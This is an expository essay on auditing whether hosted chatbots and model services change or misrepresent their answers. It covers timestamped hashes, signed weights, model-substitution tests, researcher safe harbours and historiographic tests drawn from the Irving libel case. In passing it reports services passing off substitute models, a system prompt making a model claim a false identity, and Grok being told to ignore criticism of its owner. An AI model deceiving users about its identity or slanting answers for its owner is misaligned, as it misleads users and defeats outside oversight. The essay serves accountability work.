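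A timestamping service can vouch for a record's date with a digital signature. The archive sends the service its final code, and the service adds the time and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The service never sees the replies, but it could give the code a false date. From 1995, the company Surety guarded against this by printing a code every week in the New York Times, so changing the record would have meant altering every surviving copy of the newspaper.

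A public log does the same job online. It is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot change old ones without being caught. If the archive adds a fifth reply with the hash 65, the new final code is 27 (3 × 24 + 7 × 65 = 527). Anyone who wrote down 24 the day before can check that 27 was computed from it. If the operator had secretly changed the second reply, the new code would be 69.

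Websites have relied on logs like these for years. A browser trusts a site because a company called a certificate authority has vouched for it with a digital certificate. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on users in Iran. Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Chrome has required new certificates to be logged this way since 2018.

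The logs make a false certificate much easier to notice, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, a large authority, had issued certificates for Google's sites without permission. Symantec said its staff had issued 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec eventually admitted to over 2,600.

A dishonest log operator could still show different lists to different people. Chrome therefore requires signed receipts from logs run by at least two different operators, and people who watch the logs can compare what they see. The system also works because site owners have a reason to look for their own domain names. A log of chatbot answers would need people with a similar reason to check it.

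### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash and a trustworthy date prove that a file has not changed since that date, but not that the chatbot ever gave the answer, because a forger can invent a reply and have it timestamped. They also do not prove that the answer was true, or that it was typical, since an archive could ask a question a hundred times and log only the most embarrassing reply.

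An archive can limit selective reporting by logging its questions and how many times it will ask each one before it starts, and then logging every reply. Invented replies are harder to rule out. The best protection is for several archives to ask the same questions separately, so that a forger's figures stand out. The chatbot's owner could also sign each reply when sending it, but outsiders cannot force the owner to do this.

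A hash cannot restore a lost file. If the Internet Archive had logged hashes of the shared ChatGPT conversations that later disappeared from the Wayback Machine, outsiders could use the log to prove that a copy on someone's computer was genuine, but not to recover a missing conversation.

### Signed models

Hashes work on preserved weights too. Software computes a hash for every file in the model, lists the hashes, and signs the list with the developer's key. Anyone who downloads the model can then recompute the hashes and check the signature. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the free signing service Sigstore, describes a version in which the user also checks the signer's identity through an outside login service. Sigstore records these signatures in a public log.

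Model signing became much easier in 2025. In April the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a free signing tool. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as working with models of any format or size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) reports that a common specification followed in June. The chip company NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also describes a prototype that automatically signs models when developers upload them to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site.

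NVIDIA and Google helped build the tool, so their use of it is weak evidence that other developers have widely adopted it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) still lists further standardization as future work.

Google (2025) explains that a signature lets users verify that an application is using exactly the model its developer created. This helps users detect a tampered download, but it does not make the model neutral. A signed copy of DeepSeek's R1, for example, would be genuine but still censored. Users of a hosted chatbot cannot check a signature because they never receive the weights.

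### Is the service running the model it claims to run?

With an open-weight model, a tester can run the original privately and compare its replies with those from a company that sells access to the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for four of Meta's Llama models. It gave the original and the hosted version the same 20 to 25 prompts, ten times each, then paired replies to the same prompt and counted how many characters matched at the same position.

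Two replies from one model tend to match more than replies from two different models. If pairs from the original match in 30 places on average, pairs from the service also match in 30, and mixed pairs match in only 22, the distance between the two is

$$30+30-2\times22=16.$$

The distance between identical models would be close to zero. The researchers then used the shuffling method to see how large a distance chance alone could produce.

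In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services, at less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All the services from Together AI passed. Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the study, co-founded that company. The team disclosed this and published its code and data.

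A company can fail the test without cheating, for example because it compressed the model to save money or added a system prompt. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tried the test on genuine models with different settings and system prompts, such as instructions for a customer support assistant, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. They were promoting a rival method, but *AgentProv* (2026) also finds that hidden system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest companies.

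The test can also miss substitutions. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test did no better than chance when a service sent only a fifth of its requests to a compressed version of the model. Asking the model its name is even less reliable, since the service can use a system prompt to instruct it to claim to be Llama.

Newer tests are designed to ignore harmless differences. Fang and colleagues ask about obscure facts on which a model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. For example, one model might always give the same false height for a minor lighthouse, while other models give different heights. The test caught all 155 substitutions they tried in which the replacement model would have cost a company less than the genuine one or about the same. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. Of 28 services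 they tested that resell access to well-known models, 7 failed, including 6 that claimed to offer Claude.

*API-TAIL* (2026) needs about 200 replies to test a service. It uses a private copy of the model to calculate how improbable each reply is, adjusts for the service's likely temperature setting, and counts the replies that still look unusually improbable. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 comparisons, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a tenth of the replies came from another model.

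Even with 400 replies, the test almost never detected a substitution when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer with ordinary user settings. This failure matters a great deal for detecting drift, because two releases of one model can be alike in nearly everything and still differ on a few contested subjects.

| Study | Services tested | Failed or changed | Size of one test |
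|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 | 11 | 200–250 replies |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 | 7 | 224–681 short questions |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | 189 | 29 | 48 one-word replies, one an hour |
| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | 53 | 8 | 15 one-word replies a day |

The studies in the last two rows compare a service with its own past, so they also work for closed models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for very short prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. In 23 days, 8 of 53 services changed, and one company confirmed in its public notes that it had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year per service.

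These tests cannot show what changed or why, and companies may not explain. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that, of four companies asked about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The tests are therefore most useful as a signal to repeat questions about contested subjects.

Researchers can also be wrong about which model they are studying. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 academic papers that used "shadow" services, which resell access to models in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They tested 24 offerings from three such services, and 11 failed an identity check. An archive that bought its answers this way might date them correctly but attribute them to the wrong model.

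### The app and the developer service

Even the official developer service may not match the public app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the developer and app versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by sending both the same questions within seconds of each other. The developer versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding leaked system prompts and changing the settings did not reliably close the gap between developer and app versions.

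The companies do not reveal exactly which model answers in the app, so Wang and colleagues could only match the versions approximately. An archive could avoid this problem by querying the app directly, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that this is difficult and costly.

Special hardware could provide stronger proof. Some AI chips can run a model in a sealed area, compute a hash of the software and weights loaded there, and sign it with a key built into the chip. A user could compare this hash with a published one. Cai and colleagues found that using the sealed area cut a busy server's word output by less than 3%, although they tested only a small model on one chip. The main obstacle is that the company running the model has to agree to use this hardware. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the hash would not cover a filter or system prompt applied outside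 the sealed area.

### When several archives count as one

Nobody else kept copies of Archive.today's pages that could automatically expose or correct its changes. Ask Me Twice, the Internet Archive's collection of chatbot answers, would have a similar problem if nobody else kept copies, even if its staff were honest. Printed encyclopedias were safer because the surviving copies belonged to people with no connection to each other.

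Suppose three archives each have a 10% chance of losing their records over ten years. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three lose them is 0.1%. But suppose all three collected their answers under an agreement with the chatbot's owner, and there is also a 10% chance that the owner will end the agreement and make them delete everything. The chance of losing all the records is then

$$0.1+0.9\times0.1^3,$$

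or just over 10%. A hundred more archives with the same agreement would not bring it below 10%.

Shared permission also makes agreement between the archives weaker evidence. If the owner knows which accounts belong to researchers, it can give them all the same careful answers. Three matching records would then seem to confirm each other, even though they all came from one special version of the chatbot.

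Keepers are independent only if no single decision can stop or mislead them all. They need different funders, none of them the chatbot's owner, and they should be in different countries so that one court order cannot reach every copy. They also need to collect the chatbot's answers in different ways. One might pay for developer access, another might use ordinary accounts in the app, and a third might collect conversations that users donate. They can all publish their hashes in the same public logs and still be independent.

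### Legal protection for auditors

An auditor who uses a script to question a chatbot may break its terms of use. *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation* reports that some researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. It argues that the companies' own research programmes are a poor substitute for independent access because they are underfunded, admit a narrow range of people and depend on the companies' interests.

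The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes the proposed remedy, which combines a legal and a technical safe harbour. A company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. In return, researchers have to protect users' privacy and avoid causing harm. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for such protection in an open letter in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

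In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, launched a standard agreement of this kind (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). The agreement protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. CyberScoop notes that the US Justice Department stopped seeking charges for good-faith security research four years earlier, but recording how a chatbot describes a strike may not count as security research. American copyright officials have also suggested that some common testing methods do not break the rules against bypassing digital locks, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that this is not a formal exemption and that anti-hacking law still applies.

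The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but this covers a chatbot only if regulators class it as one of these. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents up to date and show them to regulators on request, but it does not require them to publish every change to a system prompt.

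### Security, trade secrets and cost

Companies have some good reasons to resist outside checks. A published filter is easier to get around, and a rival could use unlimited automated questioning to train a copy of the model. Someone trying to misuse a chatbot could claim to be an auditor. The duties in the proposed safe harbours are meant to deal with these risks, but a company cannot always tell in advance who will follow them.

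Hashes avoid much of the conflict over secrecy. A company could publish a dated hash of each new set of weights, system prompt and filter without revealing any of them. If a court or regulator later demanded the system prompt from a particular day, it could check the text it received against the published hash. An outsider might guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the company should add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep that number secret until the check.

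This would still depend on the company publishing a hash for everything it used. The list could have gaps, as xAI's public prompt history did.

Publishing a hash costs almost nothing, but keeping every old prompt, filter and set of weights ready for inspection requires staff and storage that a small developer may struggle to afford. Frequent changes add to the work. Nebius, one of the companies that declined to explain a suspected change, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly. A public list of every change would contain mostly routine maintenance.

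## When is a changed answer a correction and when a distortion?

Genuine, dated records can show that a chatbot changed its answer, for example that it stopped naming the governor who ordered troops to fire on striking dockworkers, but not whether it was right to do so. Historians have long argued about how to judge a changed account, and many use "revisionist" as a compliment, though the term "revisionist drift" does not.

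### Revision and denial

In 2003 President George W. Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, accused critics of the Iraq war of "revisionist history". James McPherson, then president of the American Historical Association, replied that revision is the "lifeblood" of historical scholarship. Historians change their accounts because they find new evidence, ask new questions about old evidence, or see events differently as time passes. Without revisionists, McPherson wrote, Americans might still picture the years after the Civil War as the film *The Birth of a Nation* portrayed them.

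A letter writer told the American Historical Association that it was absurd to call all historians revisionists just because research continues. *All History Is Revisionist History*, an essay from the US government's National Endowment for the Humanities, concludes that the label fits so many works that it is useless for telling them apart.

How a writer treats evidence helps distinguish a correction from a distortion. The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) says historians should not invent, alter or destroy evidence, or omit evidence that contradicts their interpretation. They may still have a point of view.

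Owners can also abuse the distinction between correction and distortion. The Chinese Communist Party calls research that contradicts its official history "historical nihilism", and people who publish such research can face prosecution. An owner's claim to be fighting distortion is therefore weak evidence that its changes are corrections.

### The Irving judgment

David Irving, a British writer of popular books about Nazi Germany, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin Books, for libel. She had called him a Holocaust denier who distorted the evidence to suit his politics. English law required the defendants to prove this was true, and they won in 2000. The judge, Charles Gray, had to assess how Irving had treated the evidence available to him. He stressed in *Trial Judgement* that it was not his job to decide what had happened under the Nazis.

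The historian Richard Evans examined Irving's work for the defence. Evans (2003) explains in *The Holocaust in Court* that he and two research students had far too much material to check all of it. They chose the documents that Irving considered the only reliable evidence of Hitler's attitude to the persecution of the Jews. According to Evans in *Denial*, these covered 19 events or groups of events. As a control, the team also checked Irving's account of the bombing of Dresden to see whether he distorted evidence on another subject.

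One of the documents was a telephone log kept by Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In November 1941 Himmler noted an instruction not to kill the Jews on one transport from Berlin. Irving presented this as an order from Hitler that no Jews anywhere should be killed, although the log did not mention Hitler.

Evans argued that Irving's mistakes all supported his argument, whereas a careless historian's would have helped and harmed it more or less at random. Gray agreed, and had seen no instance in which Irving had misread the evidence to Hitler's disadvantage. If these had been genuine mistakes, Gray wrote, "one would not expect to find this consistency".

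This reasoning has a weakness, because the documents came from Irving's own case for Hitler, and a writer who sincerely believes something may repeatedly misread unclear evidence in its favour. Gray accepted that one of the errors, in which Irving had read the German word for "have" as "Jews", might look like a simple mistake. But he had other grounds for concluding that most of the falsification was deliberate. Irving said he had left out one witness's testimony because it was too long, yet it filled only five pages. He dismissed a letter about how many bodies the ovens at Auschwitz could burn as a forgery, though Gray saw little reason to doubt it. Meanwhile he relied on a report of enormous casualties in Dresden despite mounting evidence that it was forged. Gray also considered Irving's speeches and his links to neo-Nazis.

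Two of the defence's experts disagreed about when the Nazis decided to exterminate the Jews of Europe. Christopher Browning dated the decision to the autumn of 1941 and Peter Longerich to April 1942. Evans calls this a legitimate disagreement because neither man was trying to falsify the documents. The size of a disagreement therefore doesn't show whether anyone has distorted the record, which a writer can do by dropping two words from a telephone log.

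Gray never listed his standards, but Schneider (2001), in the law journal note *Past Imperfect*, drew seven rules from the judgment and Evans's report. They include considering contrary evidence, saying clearly when something is speculation, and doubting convenient documents as readily as inconvenient ones.

### Five tests

Lipstadt's lawyers had to prove that Irving acted deliberately. Someone alleging revisionist drift does not, but similar questions can help to separate a correction from a distortion:

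1. Is there new evidence, and does it support the new answer?
2. Did the owner disclose the change and explain it?
3. Do the changes, taken together, favour the owner?
4. Does the chatbot treat comparable cases alike?
5. Would the owner accept the same rule if a rival applied it?

Each question can give the wrong result, so a monitor should ask all five.

A change made after seeing new evidence can still be a distortion, because the evidence may be worthless. Irving called Auschwitz an extermination centre in the 1977 first edition of *Hitler's War* but a labour camp in the 1991 edition. In between, he had read a report by Fred Leuchter, a designer of execution equipment who had found little cyanide in the walls of the gas chambers. Leuchter assumed that killing people takes more cyanide than killing lice, but killing lice takes about 22 times as much. Irving could truthfully say that he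 had changed his account after seeing new evidence, even though the report was wrong.

A revision can also be sound without new evidence. Some revisions do follow new evidence, and NEH gives the example of Thomas Jefferson, who was accused in his lifetime of fathering children with Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved. Historians accepted this much later, after geneticists tested living descendants. More often, though, historians revise an account because their perspective has changed. A chatbot's old answer may have been wrong from the start, and its owner may correct it from a book that has been in libraries for decades. A monitor should therefore count evidence as new if the old answer overlooked it.

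The American Historical Association expects historians to note any change to a published work. AI companies would find this harder, because retraining a model can alter thousands of answers that nobody at the company has read. A company's failure to disclose a change is therefore weak evidence of a bad motive. Disclosure is also weak evidence of a good motive, since India's textbook council published a list of its cuts, which included material on the Gujarat riots. Irving usually told readers where to find his documents and argued that no dishonest historian would do so, but his footnotes helped Evans to check his work.

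An explanation is more useful than a bare announcement because outsiders can test it, as Gray did with the five pages of testimony. If a company says it removed the governor's name to keep answers short, the new answers should be shorter and should leave out other names too.

Control questions can show whether a chatbot treats comparable cases alike. If it stops naming the officials who gave an order, but still names officials elsewhere who gave similar orders, and the evidence is equally strong, the owner should explain the difference. But no two events are exactly alike, and a critic can pick the comparison that makes the chatbot look worst.

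In an exchange with Sheehan, Lemisch objected that the American Historical Association condemned denial of the Holocaust but was "agnostic" about the Armenian genocide. The association's minutes suggest one reason for the difference. In the spring of 1991, its council did not want to set a precedent of certifying historical facts, so it approved a statement that only encouraged people to study the Holocaust's significance. After bad publicity and a petition from members, the council declared that December that no serious historian doubts the Holocaust took place. It made this exception under pressure and did not adopt a rule for other genocides. A company that edits answers only when users complain could become equally inconsistent without meaning to favour anyone.

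Equal treatment is also not enough to make a changed answer a correction. A chatbot that blurred the responsibility of every official who ordered a massacre would treat them equally, but its answers would all be worse.

The last question is easier to answer if the owner's instruction is restated without names. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt instructed it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. As a general rule, this means an AI company may hide criticism of its owner and his political allies. xAI would probably object if OpenAI followed the same rule.

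Outsiders usually have to guess what an AI system's owner would accept, and their guess depends heavily on how a rule is worded. Most companies would agree that chatbots should not repeat unproven accusations against living people. That rule sounds fair, and often is, but it gives the most protection to whoever faces the most accusations.

### How unlikely is a one-sided list?

Gray did not put a number on his argument from direction, but a simple calculation shows why it is persuasive. Suppose a monitor finds 20 changed answers, and 18 of them favour the owner. If each change were an honest error, independent of the others and equally likely to lean either way, the chance of 18 or more favouring the owner would be

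$$\frac{\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=\frac{190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx0.0002,$$

or about one in 5,000.

That figure depends on assumptions that rarely hold for a chatbot, because a single cause can change many answers at once. Suppose the 20 changes came from four batches of new training text, each of which moved five answers in the same direction. At least 18 changes will favour the owner only if all four batches do, and the chance of that is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. Luck is now a reasonable explanation, even though the list of changes looks the same.

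Honest changes may also favour the owner for reasons that nobody at the company chose. The owner's supporters might write more of the web pages that the model learns from. If each independent change had a 70% chance of favouring the owner, the chance of 18 or more out of 20 doing so would be about 3.5%, roughly 180 times higher than in the original calculation.

A monitor can reduce these problems by counting causes instead of answers, since 15 answers that changed on the day of one release may be a single piece of evidence. It can also ask rival chatbots the same questions over the same period. If systems with different owners all became vaguer about the governor, the likely cause is something they share, such as new scholarship or the same web text. If only one system did, and its owner needs a licence from the governor's political heirs, a shared cause is much less likely.

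The people who judge which way each change leans should not know which answer is newer, and some of them should be sympathetic to the owner. The monitor should also choose the topics in advance, to avoid being accused of picking one-sided examples. Evans guarded against a similar accusation by starting with the documents that Irving had called his best.

### Hard cases

The Soviet encyclopedia removed its admiring article on Lavrenty Beria, a secret police chief who had helped to run the purges, without replacing it with a true account of him. He did not deserve the praise, but a correction would have told readers what he had done. The men who had deposed him had reason to avoid that, because several of them had also taken part in the purges.

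An official renaming is easier to judge if the monitor separates the name from what it implies. Suppose the government renames the port where the dockworkers went on strike. The decree is new evidence of what the government now calls the port, so a chatbot that gives both names and the date of the change is up to date. The chatbot would mislead readers if it used the new name as if people had used it during the strike, or if it hid that another country claims the port and rejects the name. Ruwiki's change from "Donetsk Oblast" to "Donetsk People's Republic" was more than an update because the new name implied that the territory no longer belonged to Ukraine. The monitor can also check how quickly the chatbot adopts names chosen by governments its owner dislikes.

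A chatbot that stops answering says nothing false, but *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that an AI system cannot become neutral through inaction, because inaction also favours a side. When America.gov refused to say who had won the 2020 election, its silence suited a president who disputes the result. Refusing to predict the next election would be reasonable, since nobody knows who will win. Whether a refusal is reasonable depends on whether the evidence supports a clear answer, not on whether the subject is political. Unlike a sanitized answer, a refusal at least lets the user see that something is missing and look elsewhere.

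The directional test works worst when an owner is reducing an existing bias. Suppose an old model made 20 errors about politics, 18 of them unfair to the right and two unfair to the left. A company that corrected all 20 would make 18 changes in the right's favour. The test would make this look extremely suspicious even though every new answer was better than the old one.

Now suppose the company corrected the 18 errors and left the other two alone. Each change would be accurate, but the company would have removed only the errors that hurt one side. A monitor who looked only at changed answers would miss this, so monitors also need to check unchanged answers, and whether the company stopped once the answers were accurate or kept pushing them in the same direction. OpenAI's published test for political bias might help, but OpenAI wrote it, so an outside test with questions fixed before the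 retraining would be better evidence.

### Is the old answer a fair standard?

A serious objection to monitoring is that it starts from an old answer, which may be wrong or biased. In McPherson's example, a monitor who used a 1930s textbook as the baseline would have flagged much of what later historians corrected about the years after the Civil War. Most of the changes would also have favored the same group, Black Americans, who were gaining political influence as historians rewrote the books, so the monitor might have mistaken a major correction to American history for drift.

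Monitoring could also discourage corrections, because a company that fixes an old error risks being accused of political interference, while leaving the error alone attracts no attention. The monitor cannot solve this problem by comparing answers with a perfectly neutral baseline. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that even judging whether an answer is neutral is often impossible in theory.

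The monitor could compare the new answer about the strike with several baselines, such as last year's chatbot, a rival chatbot, a printed encyclopedia and a history published in another country. If the new answer is closer to most of them than the old one was, it is probably a correction. If it has moved away from all of them, the owner should be able to explain why. Baselines that share a source should count as one, however, as when three chatbots learned about the strike from the same Wikipedia article.

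Primary documents are a better check because they do not depend on any reference source's earlier answers. If the garrison's telegrams show who gave the order, it matters much less which answer came first. Someone still has to consider who wrote the telegrams and why, since an officer might have had good reason to blame the governor. For many events, the surviving documents will not settle the question.

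The most useful reply is to report the change separately from the judgment about it. A monitor could report that the share of answers naming the governor fell from 90% to 75%, then argue in another section that this was a distortion. People who disagree about the governor could still check and accept the figures. Gray tried a similar separation when he declined to rule on what had happened under the Nazis. He could not fully separate the two, because he had to decide what an objective historian would conclude from the evidence about the gas chambers. Counting names is easier to separate from judgment, although someone still has to choose which names and topics to count.

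Keeping an old answer also does not mean endorsing it. NEH points out that a new interpretation of history never destroys the older ones, which later historians can still study and reuse. This is true of books in a library but not of a hosted chatbot's answers. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the baseline as the truth, but also a reason to keep one, since people need the old answer to argue that the new one is better.

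### Owners with an open viewpoint

If no answer can be perfectly neutral, owners could state their viewpoint instead of claiming to have none. A trade union might run a chatbot that tells labour history from the workers' side, and a church might run one that follows its teaching. Readers could allow for the viewpoint and compare the answers with a rival's. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* notes that reasonable people disagree and that it is hard to know whose view is best, which is an argument against making every owner adopt the same one. The American Historical Association accepts that every work of history has a limited perspective, but expects historians to disclose funding and special access that could bias them.

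Disclosure would help less with the largest chatbots, because many users will never read a statement of viewpoint and a few companies answer most of the questions. A company could also change its stated viewpoint after millions of people had come to rely on the old one. That could still be revisionist drift, even if the company announced it openly. If the statement were dated, monitors would at least know when to look for changed answers.

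An openly stated viewpoint can justify a choice of subjects, emphasis and moral judgement. The union's chatbot may spend more time on the dockworkers' grievances than on the port's lost trade, but it should not invent an order to fire or hide evidence that the governor never gave one. Irving said openly that he intended to write *Hitler's War* from Hitler's perspective, but this did not excuse distorting the documents.
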